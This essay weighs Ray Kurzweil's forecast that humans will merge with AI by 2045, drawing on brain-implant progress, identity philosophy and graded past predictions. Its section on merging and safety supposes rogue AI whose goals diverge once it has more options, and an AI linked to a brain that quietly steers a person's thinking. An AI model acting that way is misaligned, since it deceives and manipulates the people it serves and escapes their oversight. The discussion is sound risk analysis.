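Subsense, a startup in Palo Alto, plans to get nanoparticles into the brain through the nose, using something like an allergy spray. A cap containing magnetic coils would then control the particles to stimulate neurons or detect their activity. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that the company has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice, and that the cap it showed visitors was a non-working mock-up. Kurzweil became its product and vision adviser in September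 2026, so he now has an interest in the success of a company working toward his forecast.

The company's plans go well beyond its results. Chowdhry (2026) explains in *Subsense* that it aims first to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease and later to sell a consumer device for communicating with AI. Subsense describes itself as "preclinical", meaning that it hasn't begun testing on people. Other researchers have given the general idea some support by using magnetoelectric particles, which turn a magnetic field into a local electric one, to influence activity deep in the brains of mice. But Martins and colleagues warn that some nanoparticles may damage the brain's dopamine and serotonin systems.

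Subsense's particles are also much simpler than nanobots. They have no computers or engines, which makes them far easier to manufacture, but the cap has to perform most of the functions, including picking out individual neurons from outside the skull. If that turns out to be possible, Kurzweil could be right that brains will be connected to computers, even if nanobots don't make the connection.

### How many neurons by 2045

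Kurzweil expects information technologies to improve exponentially, and the number of neurons that scientists can record at once has grown that way. In *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (2011), the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording reviewed five decades of experiments and found that the number had doubled about every 7.4 years. That is more than five times the sixteen-month doubling time Kurzweil gives for computing.

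An implant with a thousand electrodes can record very roughly a thousand neurons, since some electrodes pick up several and others none. The neocortex has about 21.5 billion neurons, so recording all of them would take a little over 24 doublings of that number. The table starts from a thousand neurons at the end of 2026, which leaves 19 years until the end of 2045.

| Time per doubling | Neurons recorded at the end of 2045 | Year when all 21.5 billion are within reach |
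|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years, the historical rate | 5,900 | About 2207 |
| 2 years | 720,000 | About 2075 |
| 16 months, Kurzweil's rate for computing | 19 million | About 2059 |
| 9.4 months | 21.5 billion | 2045 |

If brain implants keep improving at their historical rate, an implant in 2045 would reach about one in 3.6 million neurons. Even if implants began to improve as fast as Kurzweil says computers do, they would reach fewer than one in a thousand by then.

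Microscopes have recorded more neurons at once than electrodes have. By 2024, researchers had used one to follow up to a million neurons simultaneously in mice. From that starting point, a doubling every sixteen months would reach 21.5 billion neurons in just over 19 years, close to Kurzweil's date of 2045. However, the method requires replacing part of the skull with a glass window and genetically altering neurons so that they glow when active. Light also scatters in brain tissue, so the microscope can image only the outer part of the neocortex, which is a much bigger problem in people than in mice.

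A useful merger might not need every neuron. The man with ALS can speak through only 256 electrodes because neighboring neurons carry overlapping information, and software can infer a lot from a small sample. If one neuron in a hundred were enough, the target would fall to 215 million, and the number an implant can reach, about a thousand today, would need to double every 13 months to reach it by 2045. That is still nearly seven times as fast as the historical rate. This estimate also covers only reading from the brain, and software can't make up for missing neurons as easily when a device has to write a precise pattern into it.

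The table doesn't rule out the merger, because a new method could jump ahead of the trend, as the microscopes did. But Kurzweil's argument depends on trends continuing, and progress would have to outpace this one for the merger to happen by 2045.

### Whether AGI could speed up the engineering

AGI might provide that break. If Kurzweil is right about 2029, millions of automated researchers could work on the problem for 16 years before the merger is due. They could search for materials that the immune system ignores, design molecular machines in simulation, and learn to interpret brain signals far better than people can. Speech implants already use language models to choose the most likely words from uncertain signals, which is one reason they make so few errors.

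Testing the devices on people will probably be the slowest part of the work. Kurzweil expects simulated "digital trials" to replace human ones, according to MIT SHASS. A simulation could eliminate bad designs early, but showing that a device is safe for twenty years would require predicting how living brain tissue reacts over that time, and researchers can check such predictions only against real brains. The first few devices would therefore still need long human trials, even if later ones needed fewer.

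Neuralink's progress gives some idea of how fast brain implants are developing. Its *PRIME Study Progress Update* records that the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to begin human trials in May 2023. That was about seven years after the company was founded. In November 2026 the FDA let it start a pivotal trial, the large study a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) reports that follow-up will last 24 months. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* notes that the implant remains experimental and that a successful trial wouldn't guarantee approval.

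If Neuralink needs a year to recruit patients, two years to follow them and another year for review, its implant will go on sale around the end of 2030, seven years after the first operation. At the same pace, nanobots would have to enter their first human brain by about the end of 2038 to reach patients by the end of 2045. An AGI built in 2029 would have nine years to invent them, learn to manufacture them and test them on animals. It seems very unlikely to finish in time if AI research speeds up only moderately. If there is an intelligence explosion, nobody can predict with much confidence what it could do in nine years.

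Governments can move faster when they want to. The first covid vaccines went from design to authorization in less than a year, because companies tested them on tens of thousands of people at once and regulators reviewed the results as they came in. But a trial could show within months whether a vaccine prevented infection, while a brain implant might fail or cause harm only after several years, and recruiting more people wouldn't shorten that wait.

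Regulators would also demand a much lower risk for healthy users. A paralyzed person may reasonably accept brain surgery to be able to speak, but someone who can already use a phone has much less to gain. Safer surgery would help. In July 2026 Neuralink reported inserting its threads without cutting open the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, and ALS News Today's *Neuralink tests brain implant approach that leaves protective layer intact* quotes the company calling this "a real path to scaling" its surgery. Countries with looser rules might also allow enhancement earlier, though their first customers would in effect be trial subjects. Whether merging would be safe, and whether someone would still be the same person afterward, are separate questions.

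### Whether people have already merged with AI

Kurzweil sometimes suggests that the merger has begun. Asked about merging brains with AI in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he points out that people have put language into machines, which he calls "a way of us expanding who we are". Sam Altman went further in his 2017 essay *The Merge*, arguing that the merger had already started because phones and social media shape what people do, feel and think.

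There is a serious philosophical argument that a tool outside the body can be part of a person's mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with a failing memory who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. He always carries it, consults it easily and trusts what it contains. They argued that the notebook does for him what memory does for other people, so it should count as part of his mind. Many people now use a phone in a similar way, and an AI assistant can do far more than a notebook.

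But if using a phone counts as a merger, then so did using a notebook long before computers existed, and the forecast for 2045 loses its meaning. Kurzweil himself doesn't treat the phone as enough. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Robot cage fights and snorting nanoparticles* that Kurzweil held up his smartphone at Subsense and said that the aim was to "get this inside the mind".

A brain implant doesn't necessarily merge a person with a computer. Vance's magazine story *The Merge*, which shares its title with Altman's essay, contrasts people who talk to AI through chat windows with Arbaugh, who would have it "fused right into his brain". In practice, Arbaugh's implant replaces his mouse. It sends his commands to the computer, but he still sees the computer's answers with his eyes, as everyone else does.

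For a healthy person, a screen is still faster than an implant. People speak at about 160 words per minute and read at about 240, while the man with ALS averages 56 with his implant. Better implants may not change this much. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, published online in 2024, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people take in about a billion bits per second through their senses but think and act at only about ten, and suggested that Musk might as well use a telephone. If their estimate is right, the bottleneck is in the brain itself, and most of a faster connection's capacity would go unused.

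Their argument applies well to implants that only carry messages between a person and an AI. It is weaker against Kurzweil's proposal, in which artificial neurons would do some of the thinking themselves, without conscious attention, as most of the brain already does. But that would require writing to the neocortex in detail, which is the least advanced part of the engineering.

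## Whether merging would preserve the person and keep people safe

Even if a device for merging with AI worked perfectly, two questions would remain. One is whether someone who merged would still be the same person. The other is whether merging would protect people from AI, as Kurzweil believes, or expose them to it. He has changed his answer to the first question, but his answer to the second has stayed much the same for years.

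### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Kurzweil (2012), in *This is your brain on neural implants*, an excerpt from his book *How to Create a Mind*, compares two ways of acquiring an artificial brain. In one, somebody scans your brain while you sleep and builds a copy, "You 2", with all your memories and a more durable body. You 2 believes it is you, and your friends are happy with it. But you still exist, and you would probably refuse an offer to dispose of your old body. Kurzweil concludes that You 2 is conscious but a different person.

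In Kurzweil's other thought experiment, surgeons replace a small part of your brain with a device that works at least as well. Nobody thinks patients with cochlear implants become someone else. The surgeons then replace another part, and another, until nothing biological is left. There was never a second you, and no single operation seems to have ended you, so Kurzweil concludes that you have survived.

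Kurzweil acknowledges that it is odd for one procedure to produce you and the other not to, since both produce an artificial brain with all your neural patterns. He answers that nature already replaces people gradually. Neurons persist, but he says their molecules turn over within a month. He therefore compares a person to a river, a stable pattern in changing material.

Kurzweil overstates how much of the brain's material is replaced, because most neurons in the neocortex last a lifetime and keep much of their original DNA. That hardly matters, since few people would say they are their DNA. A bigger problem is that natural turnover replaces a molecule with another of the same kind and leaves the brain's pattern alone, while Kurzweil's merger is supposed to change that pattern enormously.

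Ten years earlier, he had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. In an essay for Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002), he reasoned that copying him and destroying the original would end his existence, and that gradual replacement was entirely equivalent. Kurzweil (2023) republished the essay in *Who am I + What am I* with the same conclusion: "So gradual replacement also means the end of me." But if that were true, natural turnover would also constantly turn him into somebody else, and he left the puzzle unsolved. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil raises a third possibility, that "our subjective consciousness may somehow encompass all copies" of the information that defines a person.

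The puzzle may become practical if his forecasts hold. According to ICNS's *Ray Kurzweil. The Singularity is Nearer (when we merge with AI)*, he expects that nanobots will be able to copy the contents of a brain by the 2040s. People could then have backups of themselves, and would need to know whether a backup could save them or only replace them.

### Schneider's objection and Parfit's reply

The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that a long series of small changes is safe just because each one is. In *The Future of the Mind*, she imagines someone who adds a chip to improve working memory, years later adds another to connect to the internet, and keeps going. "At what point will you even be you?" she asks. Her objection doesn't depend on identifying that point, just as people can go bald even though no single lost hair makes them bald.

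Schneider describes two dangers in a passage that Fortune quotes. If chips can't support consciousness, replacing the wrong part of a brain would leave something that behaved like you but had no experiences. Even if they can, "the person who remains may not even be you" after too many enhancements. People could end their lives this way without knowing it, and whoever was left would remember choosing the enhancements.

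Kurzweil could reply that growing up is just as drastic. An adult knows far more than a five-year-old and remembers little of being one, but people don't usually say the child has died. Schneider would need to explain why a person survives growing up but might not survive enhancement. A partial answer is that enhancement would be a larger change, since a five-year-old's brain is already about 90% of its adult size.

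The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought people who argue about survival in this way are asking the wrong question. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined surgeons replacing his cells and altering his memories and character, a little at a time, until the patient was a replica of the actress Greta Garbo. The patient is clearly Parfit at the start and clearly not at the end, with no sharp boundary in between. Parfit argued that in the middle cases, once you know exactly what has changed, asking whether the patient is still him tells you nothing more.

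Parfit thought we should care instead about two psychological relations. *Connectedness* means direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a belief or character trait. It is strong if the number of links from one day to the next is at least half the number in nearly everyone's ordinary life. *Continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. A woman of ninety who remembers nothing of being five is continuous with that child but barely connected to her. He considered connectedness more important.

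To show that these relations can matter more than survival, Parfit imagined surgeons dividing his brain and putting each half into a new body. Both patients wake up with his memories and character. They can't both be him, because they are two people, but having two such successors could hardly be as bad as dying. Parfit concluded that leaving behind a replica like You 2 would be about as good as ordinary survival. He admitted that at some level he would probably always have doubts, and many people will share them.

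Someone who accepts Parfit's view can consider a merger without first deciding whether they would survive it, but would still want to know how much of their memory and character would last.

### When the brain is a millionth of the mind

In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, adapted from his book, Kurzweil (2024) expects biological intelligence to stay the same while the artificial part of each mind grows exponentially. He writes that our thinking will be "largely nonbiological" by the late 2030s, and he expects this shift to go much further by 2045.

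Suppose a woman connects her brain to the cloud in 2035, and by 2045 her mind has a million times its original computing power. If that power grows 1 percent at a time, the expansion takes about 1,390 steps, or one every two or three days. No single step seems large enough to end her existence, but after ten years her original brain provides only 0.0001 percent of her mind's computing power.

If this brain died after the artificial part had copied her memories, the merged mind might notice its death no more than we notice a day of aging. A millionth of a human brain's 86 billion neurons is 86,000, which is about how many people lose from the neocortex each day as they age, according to a 1997 estimate by the neuroscientists Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Jørgen Gundersen.

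If the woman was her biological brain, she has died, although the mind that remembers being her is unaware of it. If she was a pattern, she is still alive, but she had stopped needing her brain some time before. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) expects that if we want to match machines, we will in the long run "have to dispense with our biological core entirely."

Parfit counted the links that remain, not their share of the mind, so by his measure the size of the original part doesn't matter in itself. If the enlarged mind still remembers her life, loves the same people and carries out her plans, she has what he thought mattered. But much of her character would be lost if it kept every memory and cared about none of them, as an adult may remember wanting to be an astronaut but no longer want it.

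It also matters where the other 999,999 parts come from. If they already existed as an independent AI and surgeons connected her to it in an afternoon, the final system could be exactly the same as the one that grew over ten years. But most people would say that an AI had gained a small biological part. Kurzweil's cloud could easily be closer to this case. A company would probably train one large system and rent it to millions of customers, who might end up more like one another than like their former selves.

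Kurzweil asks where human decision-making will be once our thoughts largely use nonbiological systems. He doesn't answer, but he recommends making AI safe rather than relying on "the unstable distinction between humans and AI". To show that the woman survives, he would have to show that the added part takes on her memories and values as it grows. Schneider would have to say which kinds of change end a person, because otherwise her warning could also apply to the changes that come with a long education.

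### No scientific test of consciousness

Kurzweil concedes that no experiment can settle whether a merged or fully artificial mind has experiences. In the republished essay, he argues that only the entity itself can know, and that any consciousness detector would have philosophical assumptions built into it. He expects people to accept machines as conscious once they show the right emotional cues, but calls this "a political and psychological prediction".

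The 2024 book doesn't provide a test either. ICNS describes Kurzweil as receptive to panprotopsychism, the view that consciousness is fundamental in nature and that complex systems can draw on it, whether they are made of neurons or silicon. He also argues that, for moral reasons, we should assume a machine is conscious if it behaves as if it were.

That may be a good rule for how to treat machines, but it's a poor one for deciding whether to replace your own brain. Being kind to an unconscious machine usually does little harm, whereas you would no longer experience anything if your brain were replaced with an unconscious one. Asking the patient afterward wouldn't help, because an unconscious replacement that behaved the same way would also say it felt fine.

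Chalmers thinks consciousness would probably survive if surgeons replaced a patient's neurons one at a time with chips that worked exactly the same way. If chips couldn't support consciousness, it would either vanish when a single neuron was replaced or fade while the patient sincerely reported that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both hard to believe. But his argument covers exact substitutes, and Kurzweil's merger adds something new to the brain.

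### What Kurzweil says about the dangers of AI

Kurzweil takes the dangers of AI seriously, at least in print. He told Fortune (2017) that AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology were "potentially existential risks". In the 2024 book he writes that if people fail to meet the challenges of these technologies, "our very survival is in question", a line quoted in The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*. According to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), about 20 of the book's 432 pages deal with perils. Those pages cover AI with the wrong goals, terrorists who use AI to design viruses, and destructive nanobots.

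In the adaptation from the book, Kurzweil worries mostly about what people will do with AI. The same drone can carry medicine or a bomb, and an AI capable of stopping a nuclear attack could also help with one. He thinks military powers have strong reasons to race toward superintelligence, and that developers may neglect safety as they race. He also expects a superintelligent AI to make decisions that people can't fully understand even with an explanation, just as the best human Go player would not fully follow the reasoning of a far stronger program.

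In 2017 Kurzweil attended the conference that produced the Asilomar AI Principles, which call for investigators to be able to find out why an AI caused harm and for countries to avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons. He supports research into "eliciting latent knowledge", which looks for ways to make an AI give all the relevant information it has rather than what it predicts people want to hear. He thinks restricting AI's basic capabilities is very difficult, and has more confidence in better government and social institutions.

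He also hopes that the market will help keep people safe, because customers have to accept each step toward superintelligence. But customers can reject only the faults they notice, and a company that uses its most powerful AI for its own research doesn't need their acceptance.

His spoken answers have been much vaguer. On his podcast in October 2024, Peter Diamandis told Kurzweil that Elon Musk and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton saw a 20 percent chance of AI turning out badly. Kurzweil didn't give a figure of his own but compared AI to fire, which cooks food and also burns people. In March 2025, a moderator in Barcelona asked him whether people might lose control of AI. He replied that online information was becoming more positive and that methods for dealing with problems improve as new problems arise. Neither point shows that people could control a machine much smarter than they are.

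That October, according to MIT SHASS, he called the threats real and said he thought people were taking them seriously. In 2026 he has talked about expansion. Oreskovic reports that in September he said smartphones slow people's access to AI. In November Fortune quoted him saying that people created AI and it "did not come from Mars," a point he has made for years. But people have created many things that harmed them, so this is weak evidence that AI will be safe.

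### Whether merging would protect people

Kurzweil doesn't regard AI as a rival, mainly because he expects it to become part of us. "The digital super intelligence is going to be within us," he told Diamandis. If people gained every ability that AI had, they wouldn't fall behind it.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the dangers into malicious use, races between developers, accidents caused by careless organizations, and rogue AI that people can't control. Merging could help mainly with rogue AI. It would do little to prevent races or accidents, and it would give malicious people more powerful minds.

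Merging may come too late to protect people even from rogue AI, because on Kurzweil's dates AI would surpass the best people years before anyone could merge with it. Some AI researchers think the greatest danger could come before any merger. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10 percent.

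Gilman also reports the criticism that this figure has no basis, and it's true that nobody has a reliable way to calculate one. But if the danger is anywhere near as large or as close as Hubinger thinks, a merger in the 2030s or 2040s will come too late. Kurzweil told Diamandis that he expects exponential improvement rather than a sudden intelligence explosion. That would give people more time, but they would still have to keep AI safe for years by other means.

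Researchers worry about rogue AI because training may not produce the goals that developers intend. Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, compared training to evolution on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Evolution gave people a taste for fatty foods, which led them to eat healthily until they invented fast food, and then led them to eat badly. An AI that is helpful today might similarly turn out to have different goals once it has more options.

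If a company connected an untrustworthy AI to a person's brain, the AI would keep its goals and gain access to the person's thoughts. If the AI were already trustworthy, people wouldn't need to merge with it for protection. So merging seems to require first working out how to give AI the right goals, and can't replace that work.

Kurzweil could argue that an AI growing inside a person's mind would learn that person's values better than one trained in a data center. That's possible, but nobody has tested it, and the AI would soon outgrow the brain guiding it by a factor of a thousand. In Barcelona he said that people won't know whether an answer came from their own brain or from the AI extension. He presented this as an advantage, but it would also make it hard to notice if the AI had begun to influence the person's thinking.

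People could also lose control without any AI turning on them. A contributor to the research on "gradual disempowerment", writing for the research center Imagining the Digital Future (2026), thinks humanity could go extinct quickly through a rogue AI or through a slower loss of power. Merged people might take part in the slower loss themselves. When companies or armies compete, a system that waited for a slow biological brain's approval would be at a disadvantage, so its owner would be tempted to stop requiring that approval.

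### Attacks on the link and unequal access

A device that can write to the brain could also be used by attackers. In 2008 the computer scientists Daniel Halperin, Kevin Fu and colleagues showed that they could reprogram a heart defibrillator by radio and make it deliver a shock. An attacker who did the same to a brain implant might read private thoughts or change a person's mood. The implant's provider, which wouldn't need to break in, could alter most of a customer's mind with a software update, or switch it off if the customer stopped paying. Subsense, the company Kurzweil now advises, lists privacy, consent and control among the questions its industry has to address.

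Access is likely to be unequal, at least at first. Kurzweil isn't worried, because smartphones also began as luxuries and then became cheap. But a billionaire's phone is hardly better than anyone else's, whereas a million dollars would buy a thousand times as much extra computing as a thousand dollars. Falling prices would give everyone more computing without reducing that ratio.

Others may not want to merge. Diamandis says about 20 percent of people in his audiences are willing to connect their brain to the cloud when he asks. Kurzweil compares this reluctance to early doubts about carrying a phone. According to The Nation (2026), he has also said that people who refuse to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". If he is right, merging would be voluntary only in a narrow sense.

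Making enhancement available to everyone could create a different danger. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental problem is that superintelligence confers power and makes dangerous technologies easier to build, whether or not any AI goes rogue. Kurzweil wants the powers of AI to be "broadly distributed", but he also fears that terrorists could design a virus. He expects AI to strengthen defenses too, but that would be enough only if defenders could keep up with every attacker, which he hasn't shown.

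The researchers who expect a catastrophe would also have to show that bad goals are likely to survive testing and retraining in very capable systems. Soares's comparison with evolution shows how training could go wrong, but developers, unlike evolution, can test an AI and retrain it. Another essay from Imagining the Digital Future (2026) calls for international limits on AI that can outthink people until researchers know how to align it. Kurzweil would have to show that people can safely do without such limits after AI becomes superhuman but before anyone can merge with it.

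## How well Kurzweil's dated predictions have done

In 2010, Kurzweil calculated that 86 percent of the predictions he had made for 2009 had come true, and people who trust his dates often cite that figure. Outsiders who graded the same chapter of predictions put his success rate at 30 to 42 percent, and a stricter grader with a different list put it at 7 percent.

### Where the 86 percent comes from

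Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, used the figure in a 2026 headline, *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*. In the article, he invited readers to an event with Kurzweil if they bought 100 copies of his own new book. Diamandis mentions that Kurzweil graded the predictions himself, but he also writes that Kurzweil has been right about when things would happen. The 86 percent figure doesn't support that claim, because it includes predictions that missed their date.

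In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed his predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 147 and graded 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86 percent, and the entirely correct predictions alone make up 78 percent.

He called a prediction "essentially correct" if it had not come true by the end of 2009 but probably would within a year or two. He defends the grade with a scene from his film, in which an AI called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. In that case he would lose his bet with Mitch Kapor, but he thinks his view of the future would still have been the right one, since his critics expect such a machine centuries from now or never. That is a fair answer to those critics, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know how far to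 trust the dates, because a missed date still counts as a success.

Only 12 predictions depend on that grade, so Kurzweil's generosity in grading the other 115 matters more. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and his evidence included a line of jackets with up to 24 pockets for gadgets. He graded as correct his prediction that computers would routinely recognize their owners' faces, though he conceded that such systems were not yet widely used. He also claimed full success for his prediction that volunteers' computers, linked over the internet, would match the hardware capacity of a human brain. The largest such network, Folding@home, ran at 3.9 quadrillion operations per second, less than a fifth of his own figure for a brain.

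Kurzweil's evidence for growing interest in neural networks and similar methods wrongly included Wolfram Alpha, a website that calculates answers from structured data and isn't a neural network. He was right about the technology, but interest surged in 2012, three years later than he predicted, after a neural network called AlexNet easily won an image-recognition contest.

### What outside graders found

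Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organized the largest outside assessments. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, began with ten predictions for 2009, chosen at random. He judged five at least partly true and four at least partly false, and couldn't classify the last. If it counts as half true, and every accuracy rate was equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of Kurzweil's overall accuracy is

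(5.5 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 54 percent

Armstrong calculated that a true rate of 86 percent or more had only about a 1 percent chance of being right.

Armstrong then divided the whole chapter into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who graded them in random order on a five-point scale from true to false. A prediction counted as true if it had come true by 2011, two years late. The volunteers made 531 judgments, of which 42 percent were "true" or "weakly true" and 46 percent "false" or "weakly false". A separate group, recruited through a volunteering site called Youtopia, was harsher, with 30 percent of its judgments "true" or "weakly true" and 57 percent "false" or "weakly false". Its members did not grade the statements in random order, so he gave their results less weight.

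In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019. This time 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgments. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results: 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecided, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false. In his instructions, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong asked the volunteers to ignore how trivial a prediction was and to judge the world of 2019 rather than that of 2020, when the pandemic had suddenly moved meetings and classes online. Kurzweil had predicted both changes, but for reasons unrelated to a virus.

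The programmer Dan Luu reached a much lower figure in a 2022 review of well-known futurists. He used Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, which Diamandis had cited in support of the 86 percent. Luu found that 4 of the 59 predictions he could rate had come true, or 7 of 62 if he included some borderline cases. The stricter count is about 7 percent, which falls between Luu's scores for two other futurists, the physicist Michio Kaku (3 percent) and Patrick Dixon (10 percent). The software engineer Steve Yegge, who made predictions only about his own field and mostly looked five to ten years ahead, scored about 50 percent.

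| Grader | Predictions | Judges | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 for 2009 | Himself | 86 percent | 2 percent, with 12 percent partially correct |
| Armstrong, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 9 volunteers | 42 percent | 46 percent |
| Youtopia group, 2013 | The same 172 | Separate volunteers | 30 percent | 57 percent |
| Armstrong, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24 percent | 67 percent |
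| Luu, 2022 | 59, for dates up to 2019 | Himself | 7 percent | 93 percent |

### Why the totals are so far apart

Counts of the predictions in the chapter about 2009 differ. Armstrong counted 63 paragraphs of predictions, which he split into 172 statements. In an earlier self-assessment, reproduced in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil counted 108 predictions and graded 102 of them, or 94 percent, entirely or essentially correct. A later assessment of the same chapter put the figure at 86 percent.

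A prediction's score can depend on how the grader splits it into parts. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would guide cars over long distances, though local roads would still be conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the part about intelligent roads false and the part about local roads true. Kurzweil therefore got half marks for a prediction that had failed, since the conventional local roads were never in doubt. Luu, by contrast, required every part of a prediction joined by "and" to be true.

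Graders also disagree about how widespread something must be for a prediction to count as correct. Kurzweil wrote that cables "are disappearing" and graded this correct, pointing out that he hadn't said they would be gone. Armstrong, whose own desk was full of cables, called it weakly true. Luu called it false and noted that cables hadn't come close to disappearing even in 2022. All three knew much the same facts. A reader of Armstrong's results suggested that Kurzweil calls a product "common" once people can buy it, even if it is expensive and few people do.

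Kurzweil's figure of 86 percent covers only forecasts made about ten years ahead. In Armstrong's assessments, 42 percent of judgments were "true" or "mostly true" for forecasts made ten years ahead, but only 24 percent were for those made twenty years ahead. Kurzweil made his forecast for 2029 thirty years ahead and his forecast for 2045 forty years ahead.

Luu correctly objects that Armstrong's percentages count votes rather than predictions. If you average the votes on each of the 105 predictions for 2019 and round to the nearest grade, only three come out as true, or 3 percent instead of 12. Only 32 come out as plainly false, or 30 percent instead of 52. The other 70 fall in between, because averaging pulls disputed predictions toward the middle of the scale. Luu also complains that volunteers skipped questions, which is a serious problem for the 2009 results, where one person supplied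 almost a third of the votes, but a minor one for 2019, where 24 of the 34 volunteers judged every prediction.

Armstrong's figures seem the fairest of the five, at least for 2009. He used the book's own wording, allowed two extra years, and his reputation didn't depend on the outcome. By his count, Kurzweil was right a little less than half the time. Armstrong thought this respectable for specific predictions made ten years ahead, since such predictions can fail in many more ways than they can succeed. He was much less impressed by Kurzweil's ability to judge his own predictions.

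### Four predictions in full

For 2009 Kurzweil predicted, "A $1,000 personal computer can perform about a trillion calculations per second." He graded this correct, and by his own measure it was. A buyer could spend about $500 on an Nvidia graphics card rated at 0.9 trillion calculations per second and another $500 on the rest of the machine. Luu accepted that the prediction was technically true but refused to score it, because a chip's top speed is a poor guide to how fast it runs real programs. That objection matters less for AI than for most other software.

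His clearest hit for 2019 was about privacy. He expected people to protect themselves with "near-unbreakable encryption technologies" while databases recorded almost everything they did, and privacy to remain a major political issue. Armstrong's volunteers gave this an average score of 1.4 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), the second-best of all 105 predictions. Luu marked the corresponding entry on his list false, but the Wikipedia summary had combined the prediction with an untrue claim that cameras would monitor public places and workplaces everywhere.

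Kurzweil was clearly wrong about dictation. He predicted that by 2009 "the majority of text" would be "created using continuous speech recognition", with fewer errors than human transcribers make. He graded this partially correct because a good dictation app for phones had come out in December 2009, though he admitted that most text wasn't dictated. Armstrong judged the prediction false, citing government tests in which software still made far more mistakes than people did. Dictation has become very accurate since then, but people still type most of what they write.

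One prediction came true late. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 20 quadrillion calculations per second, his estimate for the human brain, by 2009. Roadrunner, the IBM machine he cited from that time, reached just over one quadrillion. He graded the prediction "essentially correct" because IBM was already building Sequoia, which reached a theoretical peak of 20 quadrillion in 2012. A three-year delay after a decade of exponential growth does not make the forecast "wildly, laughably wrong", as a critic called it, but the prediction would have missed even Armstrong's extended deadline of 2011.

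### Computing, bodies and daily life

None of these graders gives totals by subject, so any pattern has to be drawn from the individual predictions. Kurzweil did well on small wireless computers, digital music and films, and the spread of the internet. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he also predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998 or 2000 (sources quote different years). IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. Armstrong's and Luu's totals don't include that success.

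Kurzweil did worst when predicting how technology would change people's bodies or the way they live. Armstrong's 34 volunteers were unanimous on only five predictions for 2019, all about virtual reality, and judged them all false. Kurzweil had expected phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eye, and artificial touch so convincing that people would often prefer virtual sex to the real thing. He had also expected reliable household robots, highways closed to unassisted human drivers, and machines that let people with spinal injuries walk and climb stairs.

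A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* thinks Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but did much better on software. He points out that live captions and usable machine translation arrived only shortly before 2020, and that nobody could have predicted them just by extending the progress of the translation programs of 1999. Luu, however, still called phone translation poor in 2022.

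Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 dollars, or about $6,000 in 2019 dollars, would perform 20 quadrillion calculations per second. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares this with an expensive Apple iMac Pro that could perform 11 trillion, nearly 2,000 times fewer. Graphics cards would have narrowed the gap but not closed it, even in 2023. His hardware forecasts got worse the further ahead he looked because he expected computing power to double at ever shorter intervals.

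Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 is mostly about software, the area where his predictions have been most accurate. When he is wrong about software, he is usually some years too early. One reader of Armstrong's results gave a 15 percent chance that Kurzweil's predictions were basically right but ten years too early, and a 25 percent chance that everything would take twice as long as he expected. The first scenario would move the 2029 forecast to 2039, and the second to 2059. Language models passed short Turing tests by 2025, so AI has so far moved faster than either scenario implies.

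The merger depends on the subjects where Kurzweil's record is worst. He predicted that by 2009 researchers would have demonstrated autonomous machines built atom by atom, with onboard computers, though not yet for practical use. These would have been forerunners of his nanobots, so the prediction bears directly on the merger. He graded it partially correct because scientists could place single atoms precisely and chipmakers could make features about 30 nanometers wide. Neither achievement is an autonomous machine, and 17 years after the deadline nobody has demonstrated one built atom by atom.

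### Whether forecasters choose dates they will live to see

Critics attribute Kurzweil's optimism to his wish to be alive when his predictions come true. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, she compared the dates they gave with the years they would turn 70, and the two matched in every case. Kevin Kelly later named the pattern the Maes-Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. As Kelly states it, people tend to predict that a wonderful technology will arrive at the last moment when they could still expect to benefit from it.

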